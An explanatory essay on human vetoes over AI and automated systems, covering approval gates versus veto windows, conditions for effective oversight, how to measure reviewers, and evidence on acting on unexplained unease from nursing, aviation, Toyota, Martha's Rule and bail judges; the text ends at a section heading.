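# Human vetoes over AI systems, with and without stated reasons

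## What is a human veto over an AI system?

A human veto over an AI system is a person's power to halt the system or to block or reverse one of its decisions. A factory worker has one if he can stop a robot by pressing a red button. A bank clerk has one if the payments a program prepares wait for her signature. A programmer has one if an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps) needs his permission before it deletes a file. The idea is older than present-day AI. In *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked engineers to allow for manual override. The European Union's AI Act now requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems that count as high-risk.

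An AI system may give no reasons for its decision, and the person who vetoes that decision may be acting on a feeling she cannot put into words.

### The forms a veto takes

The simplest form is refusing approval. The system proposes an action, which waits at an approval gate, and a person withholds approval. A person can also override a particular output, replacing or reversing it while the system carries on with everything else, as when an admissions officer disregards the software's ranking of a single applicant. A pause suspends the system's operation for a time, and a halt stops it altogether. Reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect, as when a caseworker restores a benefit that a program cut off.

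The kind of veto a person needs depends on the setting. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A factory robot may need a stop button or a manual control. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that someone can disregard the output and report the problem to the supplier. Human oversight also includes actions that don't block a decision by themselves, such as flagging a case, passing it to a superior and retraining the system, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the possible interventions.

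A veto removes an option without necessarily choosing another. A doctor who rejects a program's choice of drug needs to know only that this drug is wrong for this patient. She can leave the harder task of finding the right one to a colleague or to further tests. With fewer alternatives, a veto becomes more like a choice. If a prisoner can only be released or kept in prison, rejecting one option selects the other. Halting a system also has consequences. Although a stopped conveyor belt does no further harm, a car that stops in a motorway lane may do a great deal.

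### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Both phrases are loose, and people apply the first to almost any human involvement. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead ask whether the process causally depends on the person to produce a decision.

Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an effective decision, and they compare this person to a gate. A human on the loop, whom they compare to a switch, stands outside a process that produces decisions anyway and can step in to prevent, change or override them. Their definition depends on the idea of a default, which is the course events take when nobody outside the process intervenes.

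The two arrangements can look almost identical when written down. The FAA chapter ranks automation in ten levels, and on two neighbouring levels the system acts "upon user approval" or gives the user "a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux, discussing a closely similar scale from 2000, argue that this apparently small step is a change of kind, because the person is no longer necessary and can only make corrections. They use "veto" only for the second arrangement. In ordinary speech, refusing approval is also a veto, since it too blocks the decision.

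The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto shows when that person is away. Suppose a company's software prepares 200 payments to suppliers each day, and the one clerk who reviews them falls ill. If every payment needs her approval, the company pays neither the honest suppliers nor a fraudster who sent a fake invoice while she is away. If the software instead pays each invoice an hour after listing it unless she objects, all 200 payments go out, including the fraudulent one. If she had been at her desk and attentive, both designs would have given the same result.

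Which default is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the share of payments that are wrong, *L* the loss from making a wrong one, and *D* the cost of delaying a right one. While nobody is watching, the gate costs (1 − *p*)*D* per payment on average and the veto window costs *pL*, so the gate is cheaper if (1 − *p*)*D* < *pL*. With one fraudulent payment in 200 and a loss of €10,000, *pL* is €50, and the gate is better if a day's delay costs less than about €50 per honest payment. Acting by default is better for emergency braking in a car, where delay is the main danger and a brake that waited for the driver's approval would be useless.

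One system can allow different kinds of human control over different actions. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Its emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A company could likewise let small payments through by default and hold large ones for approval.

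An approval step protects nobody if the person approves everything. A clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times without reading is still in the loop by definition, but a fake invoice among them still gets paid. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may offer better protection than a perfunctory one in it. They also define human oversight as always an on-the-loop role. This seems partly a matter of wording, since a clerk who reads each invoice before approving it plainly lowers the risk of fraud. They answer that one person can hold both roles, though running a process may dull her judgement of it.

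On-the-loop arrangements differ in timing. A person may watch the system as it runs, review its work periodically, or set limits before it starts. Baum and Laux count control as real-time if the person can act before a decision takes effect, however long she has, so decisions that an office holds overnight for review still qualify. Periodic review of decisions already in force mostly changes what the system does next time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reading students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and commenting on answers the students had already read. The course team used the comments only once to update the assistant, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

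*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that when reviewers check only a sample of past decisions, people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with errors that nobody notices. Reversing a decision afterwards therefore works as a veto only if someone finds the decision and its effects can still be undone.

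### What the person needs

A stop button and someone to press it do not yet make an effective veto. Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves it only if four conditions hold together. Each can fail while the other three are in place:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague and hits the stop button at once, but the wire behind it is broken.
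- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what an intervention would do. A careful loan reviewer may reject any recommendation she likes, but her screen shows only a case number and the word "refuse".
- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. The operator of a driverless fleet has working controls and clear screens, but hours without incident have sent his mind elsewhere.
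- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An admissions officer with every power and every fact uses the override to push down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who has fitting intentions. The supervisor with the broken button is therefore not to blame for the injury. The definitions deliberately use flexible words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" because overseeing a music recommender and overseeing a surgical robot require different degrees of knowledge and power.

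Real failures seldom fit a single condition as neatly as these examples. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result. According to the EDPS, however, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers therefore had both weak power and poor access to the facts. Other cases come closer to failing on one condition. The advisory group that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, set up for its 2020 grading algorithm could not change how Ofqual applied it. In the Australian welfare scheme Robodebt, staff could in theory reject an automated debt notice, but management's targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

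The EDPS restates the third condition as "agency", meaning the operator must be able to override when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from the operator's attention and self-control to freedom from pressure at work. Both matter, but they need different remedies. Shorter shifts, for example, may help an operator stay attentive, but they will not help an adviser whose manager forbids overrides.

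A person may also need to judge independently of the machine. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has, over years, come to resemble the warning system's predictions. She can still overrule the system, but her judgement has become less of a separate check on it.

### Triggers, and reasons that are missing

Either a rule or a person's judgement can prompt a veto. Gaube and colleagues include both when they write that people should intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. A rule-based trigger is a condition written in advance, such as an order to hold every payment above €10,000. With a judgement trigger, a person intervenes because something seems wrong, even though no written condition has been met.

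A rule applies consistently at any hour, but it covers only what its author foresaw. For example, a fraudster who learns of the limit can get under it by sending an invoice for €9,900. A person using judgement can catch that invoice, but only if they look at it. Often a rule picks out a case and a person then decides what to do about it.

A judgement trigger lets a person act before she has worked out why. Sterz and colleagues describe a worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is milliseconds from injuring someone. They regard this as a real decision under the worker's control, though they concede that others might call it a mere jolt. On their reading, a person can oversee a system effectively without having a reason ready.

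An unexplained veto is a halt or override that a person gives no reason for at the time. The person may not have time to give one, may be unable to put it into words, or may prefer to keep it private. An unexplained output is an AI decision or recommendation that reaches the reviewer without reasons. Either can occur without the other. In the following invented cases, a program recommends granting a loan and a bank officer refuses it.

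| | The officer gives a reason | The officer gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives reasons | The program cites five years of steady income; she has found that the payslips are forged. | The program cites five years of steady income; something in the interview troubled her, and she cannot name it. |
| The program gives no reasons | The program shows only a score of 82; she has found that the payslips are forged. | The program shows only a score of 82; she feels uneasy and cannot explain why. |

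In the right-hand column, her unease may come from a real sign of fraud or from the applicant's accent, and a colleague who reads the file later cannot tell which. Similarly, if the prejudiced admissions officer recorded no reasons, a colleague could not tell whether his decision came from prejudice.

### How to measure a reviewer

The most common worry about human vetoes is that people will not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking. The FAA chapter divides the resulting errors into omissions, where a person fails to notice that something has gone wrong, and commissions, where she accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence. A clerk with a veto window is more exposed to omissions, since she can make one by doing nothing, while a clerk at an approval gate is more exposed to commissions.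 The bias is most likely with a system that usually works well, because it is then sensible to attend to other tasks.

A reviewer can also err by stopping correct AI decisions, so measuring her performance takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that she stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that she stops. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines these rates for language models acting as overseers, but the definitions apply equally well to people.

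Suppose that a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer vetoes 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 10%. Only 40 of her 135 vetoes, or about 30%, stop an error, because a tenth of the right recommendations is still more than all the wrong ones. Judging her by her vetoes alone would therefore make her seem worse than she is.

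Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such figures with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) from how readily they report an error (response bias). The usual formulas are *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for response bias, where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For this reviewer, *d′* is about 2.1 and *c* about 0.2. If she grows more suspicious and stops 45 of the wrong recommendations and 190 of the right ones, her hit rate rises to 90% and her false alarm rate to 20%. Her *d′* stays at about 2.1 while *c* falls to about −0.2, which means that she objects more readily but is no better at spotting errors.

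Automation bias can lower reviewers' sensitivity to errors, because they stop looking at the evidence, or make them too reluctant to object to errors they do see. Measuring sensitivity or willingness to object requires someone to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong. For unfair outputs, Langer and colleagues point out that this first requires choosing a standard of fairness.

*Beyond Accuracy* adds a stricter measure, the "right-reason hit", which counts the rejection of a wrong output only if the overseer also names the criterion it violated. This is meant to exclude lucky hits by an overseer who is suspicious of everything. An unexplained veto can be a hit but never a right-reason hit, so telling a perceptive overseer from a merely suspicious one requires comparing a long record of such vetoes with what turned out to be true.

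## Why let someone stop a machine without giving a reason?

One reason to accept an unexplained veto is that the person may have no time to explain it, as when a worker stops a robot by reflex. But this applies only in emergencies. If a loan officer has plenty of time and still can't say what troubles her about an applicant, her employer should accept her veto only if a feeling can carry information that she can't put into words.

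### Tacit knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. His main example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it. Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The participants began to react to those syllables before the shock came, but could not say which syllables they were. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on details while attending to the whole, so they often cannot list the details.

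The psychologist Gary Klein studied judgement of this kind in dangerous jobs. In *Sources of Power* (1998) he tells of a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to water as it should have. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that he hadn't known existed. He could not explain his order and put it down to extrasensory perception.

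Klein's interview with him suggested a more ordinary explanation. The living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and the fire was strangely quiet for so much heat. In Klein's theory, the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander recognises a scene as one of a familiar type. This tells him what to expect next and what is usually done, and he checks that course of action by imagining how it would play out. If events don't match his expectations, he becomes uneasy, often before he has worked out which expectation failed. The lieutenant could tell that this was not a normal kitchen fire, and he didn't need to know what it was to veto going on.

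The story has two weaknesses as evidence. Klein and the lieutenant reconstructed the cues after the collapse, when both knew where the fire had been, so some of the cues may have seemed important only in hindsight. Researchers are also less likely to hear about officers who pulled their crews out of harmless kitchen fires.

In nursing, Patricia Benner and her colleagues defined intuition as "a judgment without a rationale" (quoted in Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*). They held that nurses develop this skill over time and often anticipate a patient's decline before any objective sign appears. Klein's account differs slightly because he thinks the lieutenant had grounds but couldn't name them at the time. If Klein is right, asking a person about an unexplained veto afterwards may recover some of the reasons.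 How far anyone should trust the feeling depends on how regular the setting is and what feedback the person has had.

### Facts that never reach the model

A person can also be right to overrule a machine because she has seen something that it was not designed to take in. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula accurately predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night, and tonight it predicts that he will. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help much, since professors rarely break their legs.

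In the same book, Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and found that the statistical ones were usually at least as accurate. A broken leg is a special case because it is rare, unmistakable and obviously relevant to the prediction. Clinicians who look for such exceptions tend to find too many.

The example is also, strictly speaking, an argument for explained vetoes, because "He has broken his leg" is a good reason that takes a second to say. It supports an unexplained veto only when the person has picked up on a relevant fact but can't say what it is. A nurse who has washed the same patient every morning for a week may react to a slight loss of colour in his face before she could say that his colour had changed, and the hospital's scoring chart has no box for that change.

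### Petrov's reasons and his instinct

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

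Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and people often tell this as a story about instinct. He also had reasons that are easy to follow. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, because so few would do little damage and would invite retaliation. He thought the warning system was new and not yet reliable. He later told the BBC that radar operators had seen no missiles, although radar could not have confirmed an attack until the missiles came over the horizon. He said he was never completely sure.

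Petrov's decision is therefore a doubtful example of an unexplained veto. His gut feeling may have been a quick, wordless version of the same reasons, as Klein's theory would suggest. Or he may have put the reasons in order later, since he gave these interviews many years after the event, and nobody can now tell which happened.

One correct call doesn't show that Petrov's instinct was reliable, since a coin toss would have had an even chance of being right. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had the same perfect record. Petrov also may not have prevented a war, because he had no power to launch anything and the commanders above him might have doubted the warning too. The case better supports a more modest point, that a person can have good grounds to reject an alarm even when the system gives it the highest confidence rating.

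### Worry as grounds for an urgent review

Hospitals offer much better evidence than single stories, because many of them have made worry an official reason to call a rapid response team. These clinicians, often from intensive care, come to an ordinary ward when a patient may be getting dangerously ill. Usually a nurse follows a rule, measuring breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs and calling the team if one of them crosses a limit or if a combined early warning score is too high. Accepting worry as a reason also lets people use their judgement and call the team when the score is still normal.

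Douw and colleagues describe two ways of including a nurse's worry. In some hospitals, a nurse can call the team because of worry alone. In others, worry only counts together with the measurements, so she has to wait until the vital signs are getting worse too, which removes much of the value of an early warning.

Their review covered 18 studies of adult wards to find out what nurses are responding to when they worry. They extracted 170 descriptions, reduced them to 37 signs and sorted these under ten headings. Many of the signs are easy to name, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, restlessness, or a patient who isn't recovering as expected. The last heading is for nurses who knew that something was wrong but could not say why. Of the 13 studies that drew on qualitative research, 11 reported this kind of knowledge, but none of the five that analysed actual calls to the teams did. Nurses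 may rarely call the teams on intuition alone. Or they may do so and then write down a more respectable reason, in which case the records don't show how many of these calls began without one.

Douw and colleagues concluded that worry can come before any change in vital signs, but wrote that it was unclear whether accepting worry as a reason to call improves what happens to patients.

In a later study from São Paulo, *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 calls made at a large private hospital in 2021 and 2022 and grouped them by what had prompted the nurse to call.

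| Reason for the call | Calls | Moved to intensive care | Had laboratory tests | Had a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% | 43% | 17% |
| Nurse's worry only | 1,263 | 40% | 55% | 17% |
| Both | 1,797 | 37% | 59% | 25% |

Forty per cent of the worry-only calls, about 500, ended in a transfer to intensive care, so these nurses were responding to a real problem even though they had no abnormal measurement to point to. The early warning score would not have helped much. Six hours before the call, it averaged a little over 2 in every group, and it exceeded 5, the study's threshold for high risk, in fewer than one case in twenty.

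The title's claim about "improving outcomes" is much harder to support. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry leads to earlier treatment and so to fewer transfers, which would explain why the worry-only group has a lower rate than the group with abnormal vital signs alone. But the rate would also be lower if the worry-only patients were less ill. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because every patient in the study had a call, so there was no comparison group of similar patients whose nurses worried but did not call. Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause and effect.

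#### Martha's Rule

England has extended this power to patients and their families. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns about her condition. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, anyone worried that a patient is getting worse and that the ward isn't responding can call for a rapid review by a different team. Callers can require only the review and cannot insist on a particular test or treatment, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026).

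NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026, 72% of them made by families and carers. Reviewers judged that 4,336 calls, or 32%, concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 574 led to a transfer to intensive or other specialist care and 1,930 to some other change in treatment. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing. Acute deterioration accounted for 60% of calls from staff, 29% from families and 20% from patients. More than 3,300 of the calls that did not concern acute deterioration still raised clinical problems, such as late medication or delayed tests.

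The scheme has kept growing. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) gives a total of 19,177 calls by July 2026, with a record 1,678 in that month. Penningtons Manches Cooper report that 5,660 of the 19,177 concerned acute deterioration and that 749 led to transfers. The share of calls about acute deterioration was therefore about 30%, down from 41% in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing reports, and the number of participating hospital sites rose from 148 to 214 in August 2025 alone, so the lower share may not mean that people have begun to call with less cause.

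People may notice deterioration that a formula misses. Staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 254 of the 1,816 ended in a transfer and 994 in another change of treatment. NHS England takes this to indicate that the rule helps identify patients whose needs the score would not have revealed, though it urges caution about the figures.

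The score does not necessarily miss four in five patients who are deteriorating. A patient with a high score will usually have a doctor at the bedside already, so the family has less reason to call. Families therefore call mostly about patients the score did not pick up. Also, a score that was normal before the call might have crossed the limit at the next round of measurements.

Counts of calls alone cannot give a hit rate, because they leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling. They also don't show what would have happened without the calls. Some of the 574 patients might have died without the transfer, and others might have had the same transfer an hour later. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without the rule, ideally by introducing it at different hospitals in a random order.

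Researchers have so far mainly studied how the rule works in practice. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from a policy research unit of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, describes an evaluation that combined case studies at three hospital trusts with a national survey and a review of existing evidence. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), patients, families and staff told the researchers that the rule amplified their voices. But only 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed had heard of it, and the researchers found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or speak little English. A further national study will look at outcomes.

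Staff face barriers too, even with clinical training and a formal right to call the rapid response team. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which many nurses did not call the team although they were worried and knew that the patient met the written criteria. The paper's own analysis of 22 articles links early action to workplaces where colleagues take a nurse's worry seriously. Fearful nurses tend to wait until the patient is visibly worse.

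### The line-stop cord and the go-around

Toyota has given its assembly workers a similar power for decades. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area. If the leader hasn't solved the problem by then, that section of the line stops until they have dealt with it. The worker needs only to notice that something is off, and finding the cause is the job of the leader and, if the fault recurs, the engineers.

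Mike Rother's *Toyota Kata* (2009) describes a plant where workers normally pulled the cord about 1,000 times a shift. When the figure fell to 700, a drop most managers would welcome, the plant's president saw it as a possible sign that people had stopped asking for help. He reminded workers to pull the cord for every problem and said the plant had enough staff to answer 1,000 calls. However, the number of pulls doesn't measure how many faults workers let pass.

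In an aviation go-around, pilots break off a landing, climb away and usually try again. Airlines set written limits on things such as speed and rate of descent for a stable approach, and require a go-around if the aircraft is outside them below a certain height. Many airlines also let either pilot call for one because the approach looks wrong, and the pilot at the controls then carries it out without debate. Under a no-fault policy, the company does not punish the crew for going around, even if it turns out they could have landed safely.

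Pilots seldom use this freedom. In a 2017 report on go-arounds for the Flight Safety Foundation, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis put the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around at about 3%. Most of the others end in an uneventful landing, so crews probably come to think the limits are too strict. Going around also carries risks. Blajev and Curtis write that about one in ten go-around reports recorded a potentially hazardous outcome.

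The 3% figure could be calculated because flight data show when an aircraft has broken the written limits. It therefore measures how pilots respond to a rule-based trigger. The data don't show when a co-pilot felt uneasy during a normal-looking approach and kept quiet, so nobody knows how often pilots ignore a judgement trigger.

### How sure does the person need to be?

In all of these workplaces, a stop is brief and causes fairly little disruption. The car moves on, the aircraft comes round again, and the patient stays on the ward unless the review finds a reason to move her. Someone then looks into what prompted the stop, so the reasons come later, often from another person.

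Because a needless stop does little harm, a person's unease doesn't have to be as reliable to justify stopping the machine. Let *q* be the chance that the unease is justified, *L* the loss that a justified stop prevents, and *C* the loss that a needless one causes. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose a clerk feels uneasy about a €10,000 invoice. Holding it for a day while a colleague phones the supplier costs €100 in time and goodwill. She should hold it if the chance of fraud is more than about 1%, so acting on her hunches does more good than harm even if they are wrong 49 times in 50. Now suppose she can only reject the invoice permanently, and rejecting an honest one loses the company a supplier worth €5,000. Her hunches would then have to be right more than a third of the time to justify acting on them.

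The same reasoning makes the figures for Martha's Rule look better. About 19% of calls led to a transfer or some other change in treatment. That would be a poor record for a permanent decision with serious consequences, but a review takes only some of a clinician's time, and without one a patient might die. This assumes that somebody is free to respond. If reviews pull staff away from sicker patients, *C* rises with every call, so the Toyota president's remark about staffing matters as much as his encouragement to pull the cord.

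Petrov had no low-risk option of this kind. He had only minutes to decide, and a mistake in either direction could have been catastrophic. A feeling alone would therefore have been weak support for his decision, and his reasons about the number of missiles mattered more. A bank or benefits office usually has time to put a case on hold and ask a colleague to review it. If nobody reviews it, the hold becomes an unexplained refusal.

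## When is a person's unease a better guide than the model?

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is when someone feels uneasy, and it is easy to guess too high.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 10 of them are wrong. The reviewer feels uneasy about 6 of the wrong decisions and 50 of the 990 right ones. Her unease is informative, since she is about twelve times as likely to feel it about a wrong decision as about a right one. But if she vetoes every decision she feels uneasy about, she blocks 6 wrong decisions and 50 right ones, so only 11% of her vetoes stop an error.

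If *L* is again the loss that a justified stop prevents and *C* is the cost of a needless one, her vetoes save 6*L* and cost 50*C*. They save more than they cost only if *L* is more than 50/6, or about 8.3, times *C*. For the clerk with the suspicious €10,000 invoice, *L* is 100 times *C* if she can put it on hold, so she should act on her unease if she is as accurate as this reviewer. If she can only reject it permanently, *L* is just twice *C* and she should let it through.

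### The break-even point

The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *H* her hit rate and *F* her false alarm rate. For each decision the system makes, her vetoes save *pHL* on average and cost (1 − *p*)*FC*. They are worthwhile if *pHL* > (1 − *p*)*FC*, which rearranges to

*L*/*C* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*F*/*H*].

The first bracket is the number of right decisions for every wrong one, here 99. The second is how often right decisions trouble her divided by how often wrong ones do, here about 0.084. Multiplying the two gives 8.3 again. If her unease had nothing to do with errors, *F* would equal *H* and the break-even ratio would be 99, at which the company would do just as well to stop every decision.

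| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Wrong ones that trouble her | Right ones that trouble her | Vetoes that stop an error | Break-even *L*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 25 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.6 on average | 50 | 1% | 83 |

The system's error rate makes the largest difference. If it falls from 100 errors per 1,000 to 1, a reviewer with the same instincts goes from being right in more than half of her vetoes to being right in about one in 85. When errors are rare, she gains more by halving her false alarms than by catching nearly every error. At 10 errors per 1,000, even if she caught all ten, she would still raise 5 false alarms for each error caught.

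Of the 944 decisions that don't trouble her, 940 are right and 4 are wrong. If an error does more than 940/4, or 235, times as much harm as a needless stop, the company should stop even those decisions. It should therefore act on her unease only if the ratio is between about 8 and 235. Below that range it should let the system run, and above it the system should not be making these decisions.

These figures give every error the same weight, however serious. A reviewer whose unease mostly picks out serious errors is more useful than her hit rate suggests.

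### When a job can teach intuition

An employer often can't fill in *H* and *F*, because that takes a long record of which decisions turned out wrong. It can instead ask whether the person's work gave her a chance to develop good instincts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career on experiments showing how intuition fails, worked on this question with Klein, who had mostly studied successful intuition. They mostly agreed, although they had expected not to.

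*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are related to what the person is judging. She must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, though she need not be able to name them. Learning them takes practice and good feedback, and prompt feedback helps because she can still connect the outcome with what she noticed.

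An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many good bets, but skill still improves their results over time. Stock prices lack this regularity, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. A trader can therefore practice for decades without any reliable pattern to learn from.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. A veto can distort feedback too, because a clerk who permanently rejects an invoice may never find out whether it was legitimate. She can then go on believing that all her rejections were right.

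Strong unease is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt confident about each new candidate. People can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels, so a reviewer who is absolutely certain something is wrong isn't necessarily more reliable than one who is mildly uneasy.

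#### A nurse, a judge and a reviewer of AI agents

Nurses who watch for deteriorating patients meet both conditions fairly well. Illness produces physical signs, and the patient usually gets better or worse within hours or days. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers took them through particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and a training course now teaches them to newcomers. This supports tacit knowledge more firmly than the story of the fire lieutenant does, but confirming that the cues exist doesn't establish how often nurses raise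 false alarms.

A bail judge is in a much worse position. She has to predict what a stranger will do over the coming months, and if a defendant she releases is arrested again, he may come before a different judge. She never learns what the people she detained would have done. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, lists court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly. It lists test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters among those that develop real expertise.

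Neither paper covers people who review AI agents, but the two conditions suggest a mixed answer. A programmer who knows her company's software has probably seen many commands go wrong and found out within minutes, so her unease about a command deserves attention. She has had far less chance to learn what a subtly mistaken plan looks like, because some of its effects may surface weeks later or never. If she blocks an action, she won't see what it would have done. The cues may also change when the company replaces the agent's model, making what she learned from the old one less reliable.

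Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skills "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. They give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A clerk's good record of catching arithmetic errors in invoices is therefore weak evidence that her hunches about who is dishonest are right.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

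Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested such hunches in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. The judges and the algorithm therefore had the same goal, which the researchers could measure.

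The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts the points into two risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The judge sees the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. She also sees facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warning from the officer who prepared the report.

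Judges could override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Defendants who couldn't pay the bail the judge set count as detained.

#### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more cautious than its designers, which is a difference in values and not in skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 85% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. The measure is

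Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate),

and a positive value means that the judge did worse.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. The researchers dealt with this problem by using the court's rota. Within a shift, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so after adjusting for the shift, the judges had similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

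If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been the rate for the whole population. No judge did, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line of best fit to a 100% release rate, which gave an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then repeated this for only the defendants with scores at or below a given cutoff, using a series of cutoffs, to get the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

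#### What the overrides achieved

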